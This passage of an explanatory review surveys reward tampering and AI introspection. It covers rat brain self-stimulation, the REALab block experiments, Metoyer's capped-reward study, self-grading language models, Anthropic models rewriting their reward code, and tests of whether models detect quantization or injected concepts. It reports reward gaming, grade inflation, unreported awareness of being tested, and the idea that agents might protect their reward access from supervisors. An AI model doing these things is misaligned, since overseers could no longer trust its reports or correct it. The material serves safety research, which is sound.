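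Designers may be able to keep this knowledge from affecting behaviour. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can learn the best behaviour for a world without interruptions even when people do interrupt them, as long as the interruptions are not too frequent. Such an agent can know about the interruptions, provided its learning rule does not count them against the actions that came before. This approach is more promising than hiding the hardware from the agent, because the agent can still learn that water damages its wiring.

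Ignoring one chosen event still has a drawback, because the agent has no reason to prepare for it. A robot that acts as if nobody will press its switch will not try to avoid being halfway down the stairs with a full bucket when somebody does. Designers would also have to identify every event that the agent should ignore, including a dead battery or a software update if either could be used to stop it. A dead battery might sometimes be an accident the robot should avoid and at other times a deliberate shutdown it should accept.

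## Experiments in which learners can change their own reward

A theory of incentives can show that a learner would gain by interfering with its reward, but not that a real learner would do it. Experimenters have tested this, first with rats, by giving a learner an action that changes its own reward signal and recording how it then performs its normal task.

### A pedal that stimulates the brain

Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that electrical stimulation of a rat's brain could work as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), the discovery began when the psychologist James Olds was using a hand-held button to send brief currents through an electrode in a rat's brain while the rat walked around an open area. He noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the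 last current.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the experiments that followed. Each time a rat stepped on a pedal, current passed through the electrode for up to half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal to get more. The pedal was next to the only opening in the box, so even when it did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour after that. When it delivered rewarding stimulation, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. With some electrode positions, the rate reached 7,000 an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

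Olds considered whether the small box had merely produced a compulsion to press. In a maze with the pedal at the end, rats took over 100 seconds on average for their first run. Their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. They had received no stimulation yet on those days, so they must have been using what they had learned earlier. In another test, rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a second pedal. They endured far more painful shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating.

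The effect depended on where the electrode was. Of 76 electrodes in an early experiment, 36 made rats seek stimulation, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 did neither. Some rats also pressed more slowly when they had unlimited access. One with an electrode in the forebrain pressed the pedal 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day, and the same number of times when it had access for 24 hours.

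A rat in these experiments had to learn where the pedal was and that pressing it led to reward. It did not need to represent the electrode or the part of its brain that the current reached. Pressing the pedal is tampering only by analogy, since a rat has no designers. The current seems to excite cells that normally respond to rewards such as food and sex, even though the rat is not eating or mating.

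### Hungry rats and human patients

In later experiments, rats had to choose between stimulation and food. Routtenberg and Lindy studied hungry rats that could press a bar for food while stimulation was also available (*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, 1965). *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) reports that rats in a series of such studies chose stimulation even when this led to starvation.

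The 2015 paper argues that its results refute the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. Its researchers stimulated rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. However, these rats did not have to press anything, so they could eat and be stimulated at the same time. The earlier rats may have starved because pressing took the place of eating, which the new experiment could not test. When slightly underfed rats did have to choose between sugar and stimulation, in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017), they either preferred sugar or had no preference.

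Doctors have also given patients control of electrodes in their own brains. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment by Robert Heath's group at Tulane University. A 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures was given a lever and a button, each of which activated one electrode. The researchers varied which electrodes the controls activated and the strength of the current.

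*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes from the case report. At her worst, she used the stimulator all day, neglected her hygiene and family, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged for help limiting her access, then demanded the device back. She often tampered with it to try to increase the current.

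The rats only used the pedal as the researchers had set it up. The woman knew she had a stimulator and that a stronger current was possible, so she could try to change the device itself. This is only one patient, but her case illustrates how knowledge of the machinery can lead to kinds of tampering that nobody set up in advance.

People may stimulate their own brains frequently for reasons other than pleasure, as two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) did with some brain regions. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. The two usually occur together but depend on partly different brain processes. In one study that Berridge describes, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions too weak to produce any feeling they could report. A signal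 can therefore drive behaviour without being enjoyable, and an artificial learner could become fixed on its reward signal without feeling anything.

### Reward stored in movable blocks

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the reward reaches the learner through software that its actions cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection by using a simulated three-dimensional world that stores the reward in the positions of two blocks. The learner can push and carry these blocks like any other object.

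The reward is the distance between the blocks along one axis. Suppose the base block is at position 2 and the learner earns a reward of 1. The software moves the other block to position 3, and the learner reads 3 − 2 = 1. If the learner has carried the base block to position −3, the software still moves the other block to 3, because it calculates the position from the base block's original location. The learner now reads 3 − (−3) = 6, and every later reward will also be 5 too high. If the learner moves the other block instead, the effect lasts only until the software repositions that block at the next reward.

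The task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and large apples were worth 10. The large apples were behind a door that the learner could unlock by standing on a sensor. The researchers compared three kinds of learner.

| Learner | What the blocks stored | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Points just earned | Went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples |
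| Learner that maximised advice one step at a time | How good the latest action was for the long term | Collected apples until it was next to a block, then picked it up |
| Imitation learner | The action a skilled player would take | Collected apples and ignored the blocks |

The learner that followed advice tampered only when a single action would change its reading, because it did not plan further ahead. The imitation learner could in theory have made its task easier by fixing the blocks in place, so that the demonstrated action was always the same, but it did not. Its training only made the demonstrated actions more likely, which did little to teach it to move the blocks.

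Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the difference between the value the software wrote and the value the learner read. They acknowledge having no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. A learner that knocks a block over while chasing an apple and one that carries the block off can produce the same measurement.

A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), proposes a way to remove the incentive to tamper. At each step the learner draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating.

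Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing the block adds 10 to any rating the learner receives. A standard learner gets 1 for collecting and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. In the new method, the action the learner asks about doesn't affect which action it performs. If it performs each action half the time, pushing adds an average of 5 to the ratings for both actions. The learner then gets an average of 1 + 5 = 6 for collecting and 0 + 5 = 5 for pushing, so it learns to collect apples.

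Uesato and colleagues found that learners trained this way avoided tampering in REALab and still did well at the task. The supervisor only had to rate the actions on their merits, not recognise tampering. But the guarantee holds only if tampering affects every rating equally. If pushing a block raised only the ratings for pushing blocks, the effect would no longer cancel out. The supervisor also has to judge each action's long-term consequences correctly.

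### A reward with a ceiling

Tampering with the blocks was attractive because it could add far more reward than apples could. Limiting the reward from tampering might therefore keep a learner on task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this idea with a reward for relieving simulated needs.

The main task, DoorKey, takes place on a small grid. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns between 0.1 and 1 point for doing so, depending on its speed. The agent also has three "needs", which are numbers between 0 and 1: one to see new views, one to pick something up and one to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step, and the matching event lowers it. The total drive is the sum of the squared needs,

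D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the extra reward at each step is the drop in D. If D rises, the extra reward is negative. At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

In some runs, an action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives a reward of 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.0625 after ten steps. D is then about 0.012, so using the action again gives a reward of about 0.012, which only recovers what the agent lost while the needs were growing.

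The same reasoning gives a limit for the whole episode. If Dₜ is the drive after t steps and the episode lasts T steps, the extra rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every term except the first and last cancels. D_T cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75, however often the agent presses. The learning algorithm weights each reward 0.99 times as much as the one before. This does not raise the limit, because each intermediate Dₜ is then subtracted with a slightly larger weight than it is added, which can only lower the total.

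An agent that fails the task can therefore earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that agents could always earn more by solving it. In the DoorKey settings with the reset action, pressing once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46. The best policy would tamper a little and still reach the goal.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. Normalisation in the table means rescaling the training signal within each small batch of experience to keep its typical size the same. KeyCorridor is a second task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

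| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Runs that solved it with the reset action | Runs that solved it without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Overall, agents with the reset action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The extra reward helped as long as the agents could not reset it. With normalisation on, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with no extra reward, 20 of 20 with the slow-growing needs, and 1 of 20 with both the slow-growing needs and the reset action.

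### Failing to learn the task

The DoorKey agents failed because training did not find the behaviour that solves the task, not because they had found something that earned more reward. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they earned a total of about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

The trained agents' choices stayed close to random. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the reset button about 14% of the time. The trained agents pressed it between 6% and 27% of the time, and those with slow-growing needs pressed it less often than a random agent would. Metoyer considers it safer to say that the algorithm failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

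Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that an agent acting at random already presses about 91 times in a full episode. This keeps its needs low and earns nearly all of the 0.75, so it can improve little except the timing of its presses. The frequent small rewards for pressing may also mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nearly all the agents reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 runs that reached it and ended in failure, only seven had partly learned the task before getting worse. The others probably reached it by luck and never learned from it.

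Charging the agent for each press solved the problem. The table shows DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still used the reset action at least once per episode, but all of them solved the task. They learned more slowly than agents without the reset action. A designer can penalize tampering only after identifying the action that causes it, which was easy here because the experimenter had added that action.

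Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were not supported. One was that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small to help and that only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. Another was that, without the reset action, agents in KeyCorridor would game the reward as some had in DoorKey. Those DoorKey agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need, and they did this more often when the needs grew faster. By the end of training, only one of 80 KeyCorridor agents was still picking up the key repeatedly, and that agent also solved the task. A formula for predicting how often agents would game the reward also failed.

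Metoyer reports these failed predictions alongside the successful ones, which makes the main result more credible. However, readers have to trust the dates given for the predictions, and Metoyer calculated how much reward solving the task could bring only after the experiments had finished. All the runs used PPO with nearly the same settings. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed almost random.

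### Language models that grade themselves

Companies increasingly use language models to evaluate their own answers during training. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score is its reward.
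- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades its answer from 0 to 1, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades its answer, and the grade is its reward.

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score.

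The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. The external score in the control condition was about 0.20. Grade inflation for summaries was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The difference suggests that the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that was present anyway. Inflation for film reviews was only about 0.20 when grades set the reward.

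Part of the apparent overconfidence may come from the external score, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so a model that gives it a high grade is not necessarily wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, which used the same score and grading prompt.

Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy when the grade is the reward, because a grade of 1 always earns the maximum and an honest grade for an imperfect answer earns less. Unlike in Metoyer's experiment, the reward itself favours tampering. Inflating grades need not mean giving up on the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while doing so.

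A model can learn this by trial and error, without knowing anything about its own machinery. Africa and Ting suggest that a model with more awareness of its situation might inflate its grades even when they do not affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it. Their experiment did not test this, and both models are far less capable than current ones.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks with rewards they could exploit, by means ranging from flattering the user to altering a checklist. They then gave the models access to code that computed their reward. The models rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, while models without the earlier training did not do so in 100,000 trials. The models had never been rewarded for rewriting the code, so trial and error with that action cannot explain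 the result. However, the researchers had put the code in front of the models, so they did not have to discover it by themselves.

Later work has found related failures in simpler environments. Metoyer describes a 2026 study by Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao of language models in text versions of small grid worlds. Reinforcement learning made the models settle on strategies that earned some reward before they had discovered safer ones. Encouraging slightly more random behaviour had no effect, and encouraging much more made training unstable. This makes it less likely that adjusting the same setting would have helped Metoyer's agents, though the models and tasks were very different. In another 2026 study, Hilda Osei trained a network on a simulated cleaning task, and it learned to get nearly the maximum reward from a cheap sensor without ever achieving the real objective.

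### What a ready-made lever leaves out

In most of these experiments, the learner could change its reward with a single action. The experimenter had already found a way to tamper, which is the task where a self-model would be most useful. An agent choosing at random among seven actions needs about seven tries to hit a reset button. If it had to perform ten particular actions in order, its chance of doing so from any given step would be about one in 282 million (7¹⁰). In two million random steps, it would have less than a 1% chance of finding the sequence, so training would probably have nothing to reinforce. An agent that could predict how each action affects its reward channel might work out the sequence without having tried it.

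An agent with more powerful actions needs less exploration to discover tampering. Kumar and colleagues point out that if an agent chooses among high-level instructions, a single choice can set off a long series of smaller steps that ends in tampering. For example, a language model that can run commands on a computer can replace a file with one command. Accidental tampering is also more likely when the feedback mechanism is close to the objects the agent needs for its task, as when an apple led the advice-following learner to a block.

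Metoyer's agents also received the current level of their needs as an input, so they could directly observe part of their reward channel. This input is far less than a self-model, and the experiment did not test whether the agents would have behaved differently without it.

The simulations also had no supervisor who could notice the tampering and stop it, so the agents had no reason to hide what they did or protect their access. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) relays an unpublished account of macaques that would not let go of a device that stimulated their brains, and of a mechanic who rigged up an aircraft motor to pull it away. The story suggests that learners might protect their access if someone tried to remove it.

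Researchers could directly test how a self-model contributes to tampering by using a reward mechanism that takes a long sequence of actions to alter. They could train two groups of agents on the same task and give only one group an accurate model of the mechanism. They would also have to vary whether the agents' goal was to maximise the reward signal or to complete the task, because a self-model alone gives an agent no reason to tamper.

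## What language models can detect about their own machinery

A robot that starts without a self-model has to move to learn about its body, but a language model can describe the kind of machinery it runs on without measuring it, because it was trained on a large amount of text about processors, memory and neural networks. Researchers have tested whether models can also detect the condition of their own machinery by altering models' weights and activations and then asking the models about them.

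### Three sources of self-knowledge

Suppose a company saves memory by storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits, and a user asks the model how precise its weights are. The model could repeat a claim from its training text, such as that companies often use 4 bits. It could infer the answer from its present input, which might include a configuration file or garbled text it produced earlier. The third possibility, and the only one that would resemble proprioception, is that the less precise weights change the model's activations in a way that affects its answer directly.

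In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for introspection that help separate these sources. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would produce a different description. That influence must stay inside the model instead of passing through text it has already produced. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before describing it.

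If a model calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to, the claim is accurate but fails the second criterion. If it infers a fault from its own strange answers, it fails the third. The fourth is the hardest to test. If experimenters stimulate the activations for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may answer correctly just by beginning a stock sentence and filling the gap with the most active word. Lindsey found only indirect evidence that any model meets this criterion.

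### A Gemini model in a wheeled robot

*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* tested what a model could infer about itself from its current inputs. The researchers connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot without telling the model what it was. Each observation combined a camera image with the robot's position, velocity and acceleration, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The prompt avoided technical terms such as "sensor". The model estimated what it was, how big it was, how it moved and what surrounded it, then wrote a summary that became part of the next prompt.

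The robot explored for three and a half minutes and produced 657 observations. (The paper also gives a sampling rate of one per second, which would produce only about 210.) The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0 out of 5. Its score for identifying itself soon settled near 4 and averaged 3.27. It estimated its size poorly.

| Dimension | Mean estimate | Actual size | Error |
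|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 240 mm | 541 mm | 56% |
| Height | 340 mm | 225.5 mm | 51% |
| Width | 340 mm | 581 mm | 41% |

These estimates still scored 3.14 out of 5, because the scoring rules rewarded plausibility instead of measuring the error. The judge was another copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so any mistaken assumption the two copies shared would not have lowered the score.

The answers depended on the inputs. Without the camera, the self-identification score fell to 1.66, and the model usually identified itself as a hovering inspection drone. Without the summaries of earlier answers, its scores jumped between 0 and 5.

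However, the model already knew a lot about robots from its training. Few things other than a mobile robot produce a stream of wheel positions, obstacle distances and camera images, and the paper's description of the answer format lists "a robot" among its examples. A useful control would be to give the same recordings to a model with no robot and ask it what had produced them. If that model did equally well, the original experiment would have tested the interpretation of sensor data, not self-recognition. General vision-language models also scored mostly near chance at matching joint angles to a visible body in the humanoid study, so a model that guesses its type of body correctly may still lack a usable representation of that body.

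A separate navigation program drove the robot, so Gemini could not compare its own commands with the movements that followed, as the four-legged robot of 2006 could. Because the robot sent its data to Gemini over an online interface, the processors that computed the answers were somewhere else. "Mobile robot" was the correct answer to the researchers' question, but it described the source of the data, not the machinery that ran the model.

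### Models that cannot report their own quantization

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) altered the machinery that runs four models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights.

They quantized each model from 16 bits per weight to 8 and to 4. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of these, so if the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. Two other methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to find quantized weights that harm the model less.

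Izawa and colleagues asked each model whether anyone had modified it, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They used 240 wordings of each question, collected three answers to each wording, and turned off step-by-step reasoning. The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and results varied widely between quantization methods. They attribute the shifts to a general decline in performance, not to awareness of it.

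They then included one of each model's earlier answers in its prompt. The models did not consistently improve, although a patient with anosognosia had recognised her paralysis when she saw herself on video.

With 8-bit GPTQ, no model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by more than 0.2 points. Failing to report such a small change is not much like failing to notice a paralysed arm. But other versions were badly damaged. Simple rounding to 4 bits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1 to 25.8.

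The researchers trained linear probes to test whether the models contained any trace of quantization. They gave identical prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model and recorded the activations at the last word of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at identifying the version was at chance before the first quantized layer, nearly 100% immediately after it, and above 80% through the remaining layers.

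The models' written answers contained almost no such trace. When the researchers fed those answers into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on its activations, the probe's accuracy stayed just under 40%, compared with 33% for guessing. This explains why showing a model its own text did not help.

They also tried to teach the models to recognise quantization. In one experiment, they trained the 16-bit model to judge text written by all three versions. In another, they trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, on all three versions. The prompts were identical, so only internal differences between the versions could reveal the right answer.

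| Test | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | Nearly 100% in early layers, above 80% later | 33% |
| Probe on written answers | Just under 40% | 33% |
| Trained model, judging one text | 35–39% | 33% |
| Trained model, comparing two texts | 58–64% | 50% |
| Trained model, comparing three texts | 61–63% | 33% |
| Trained adapter, quantization method from training | 100% | 33% |

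The trained models could pick out 4-bit text when comparing it with other text, but could hardly recognise it on its own. The adapter passed 90% accuracy within about 600 training steps. In a control run, training it on three identical 16-bit copies with different labels never raised accuracy above chance, so the adapter's success depended on real differences between the models.

Detection did not carry over to other kinds of quantization. An adapter trained on GPTQ labelled every 8-bit model made with AWQ or simple rounding as 16-bit. Changing GPTQ's group size, the number of weights that share a scale, also sharply reduced accuracy. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. The adapter had learned the traces of particular methods rather than a general sign of low precision. The adapter also made the unmodified 16-bit models more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized.

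The study covers models of up to 32 billion weights. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might do better. Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to remember its normal state and report departures from it, which might generalise better than learning a label for each method.

### Information that is present but not usable

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network can use it. Suppose quantization shifts one activation from about 1.0 to about 1.2, and it normally varies by about 0.05. An experimenter with labelled recordings from both versions can set a threshold at 1.1 and classify about 98% of them correctly. The model has no such recordings and runs as only one version at a time. Nothing in its training connected a value of 1.2 with the words "4-bit", so the shift does not change its answer. The adapter supplied that connection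 for a few methods.

The first condition for planned tampering is that the agent has a usable representation of the part it would tamper with. A trace of quantization that only a probe can find does not meet this condition.

A model can also contain information about its own processing that it does not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) added the activations for a concept to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation, then asked it whether anyone had done so. The model usually denied it. Its middle layers contained a clear signal that someone had, but the signal weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI systems might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

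The explanation in the prompt also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had used. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect answers would carry about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9), so identification remained poor, but a general tendency to answer "yes" could not have produced any of this gain.

Information can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When they applied this method to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model represented a situation as a test but did not mention this. Because the training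 rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A model's failure to mention something about its situation is therefore weak evidence that it lacks that information.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey's main experiment tests for internal access by planting a concept in a model's activations. The procedure for the word "bread" is:

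1. Ask the model to talk about bread and record its activations h(bread) just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words, which leaves a vector v that stands for bread.
3. Tell the model that someone may have injected a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
4. While the model processes the question and answers it, replace the activations h in one layer with h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection.

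A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer that reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before naming the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Their false-alarm rate is therefore low but not necessarily zero, since a model with a 3% rate would still give none in 100 trials about 5% of the time. Random vectors worked less well than concepts, and Opus 4.1 detected them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

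The explanation in the prompt mattered here too. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. The experiment can confirm only that the model detected something and identified the concept, so the model may have made up many of the other details in its successful answers, such as that a thought felt intrusive.

Noticing an injection and naming it seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on openly available models, analysed their wrong guesses, and concluded that the models could often detect an injection without being able to identify it. *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, gives detection rates of up to 53.9% for Qwen3-235B and 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, again with no false alarms. A model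 may sometimes name the right concept only because the injection makes it likely to mention that concept whatever the question.

### How a network detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injections. The model detected about 39% of them and gave no false alarms. The paper analyses the network in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features, called gates, is active by default and pushes the model towards answering "no". Hundreds of thousands of other features each respond a little to activity in a particular direction. When an injection activates enough of them, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

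The researchers tested this account by interfering with the gates. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into a run without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

The ability to detect injected thoughts came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B learned to distinguish the two cases when developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate good answers.

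Assistant training also seems to suppress honest reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate test, they trained a fixed vector and added it to one layer. This raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in that training and caused no false alarms. They think the vector mostly made the model more likely to report what it could already detect. A low detection rate can therefore partly reflect a tendency to deny injections that the model can detect.

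In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a question that was harder to answer correctly by guessing. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not use what it had already written as a clue.

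The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. But they also reported a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 87% of such trials when the positions were labeled with shuffled digits. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the success rates would probably be lower for concepts in general.

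Researchers found two groups of attention heads that affect a model's reports of a position in the text. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between positions. About 32 heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. Redirecting those later heads to another position usually changed the answer to that position. The reports therefore depend on specific internal activity, and changing that activity can make them wrong.

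### Training a model to detect steering

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, which is called steering. They often use steering in safety tests and assume that the model can't detect it. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect steering and tested them on vectors for 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the seven gave false alarms in the main test.

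In theory, how easy an injection is to detect depends on

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ describes how the activations normally vary. If only one activation changes, this is the size of the change divided by its usual spread. An increase of 2 in an activation that usually varies by 0.5 gives an SNR of 4. The formula predicts a sharp threshold, and Gemma 2 9B did detect almost nothing at strengths below 1 but more than 90% of injections at strength 2.

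Like the quantization adapter, the trained detectors worked mainly on examples similar to their training examples. Rivera and Africa calculated vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them to the same length. Detection rates were at least 64% for vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors and at most 9% for the others. The training also included random vectors, which the models learned to reject. A model trained this way would therefore probably miss an unfamiliar kind of interference.

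Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five models tested gave those answers more often after detection training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. After the training, Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%, and Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

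### When "yes" does not mean detection

Injecting a thought into a model might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. A low false-alarm rate does not rule this out, because researchers measure that rate without an injection. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (July 2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain tested Llama-3.1-8B for this bias. They asked it whether it detected an injected thought, and also asked questions whose answer is plainly "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

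For each question, they measured how far an injection shifted the model's preference from "no" towards "yes". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost the same size. Subtracting one from the other left nothing that could count as detection. Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the problem does not affect every model. But a study that reports only hits and false alarms cannot rule it out.

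Hahami and colleagues therefore asked which of several sentences contained the injection, because a general tendency to say "yes" would not favour any one sentence. With five sentences, Llama 8B chose correctly about 88% of the time at its best layer and strength, and the 3B version about 65%. The 1B version did no better than chance. So the same kind of model can fail a yes-or-no test and still have some usable information about where its activations changed.

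Training on this task raised the 1B model's average accuracy with ten sentences from 9.6% to 60.6%. The researchers also report that the training carried over to judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection, but average accuracy there rose only from below chance (30.2%) to about chance (52.2%, where guessing would score 50%).

| Study | Model | Hits | False alarms | What counted as a hit |
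|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 of 100 | Detected and named |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | 0% | Detected |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | About 39% | 0% | Detected |
| Zou and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% | Correct position out of ten |
| Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% | Detected |

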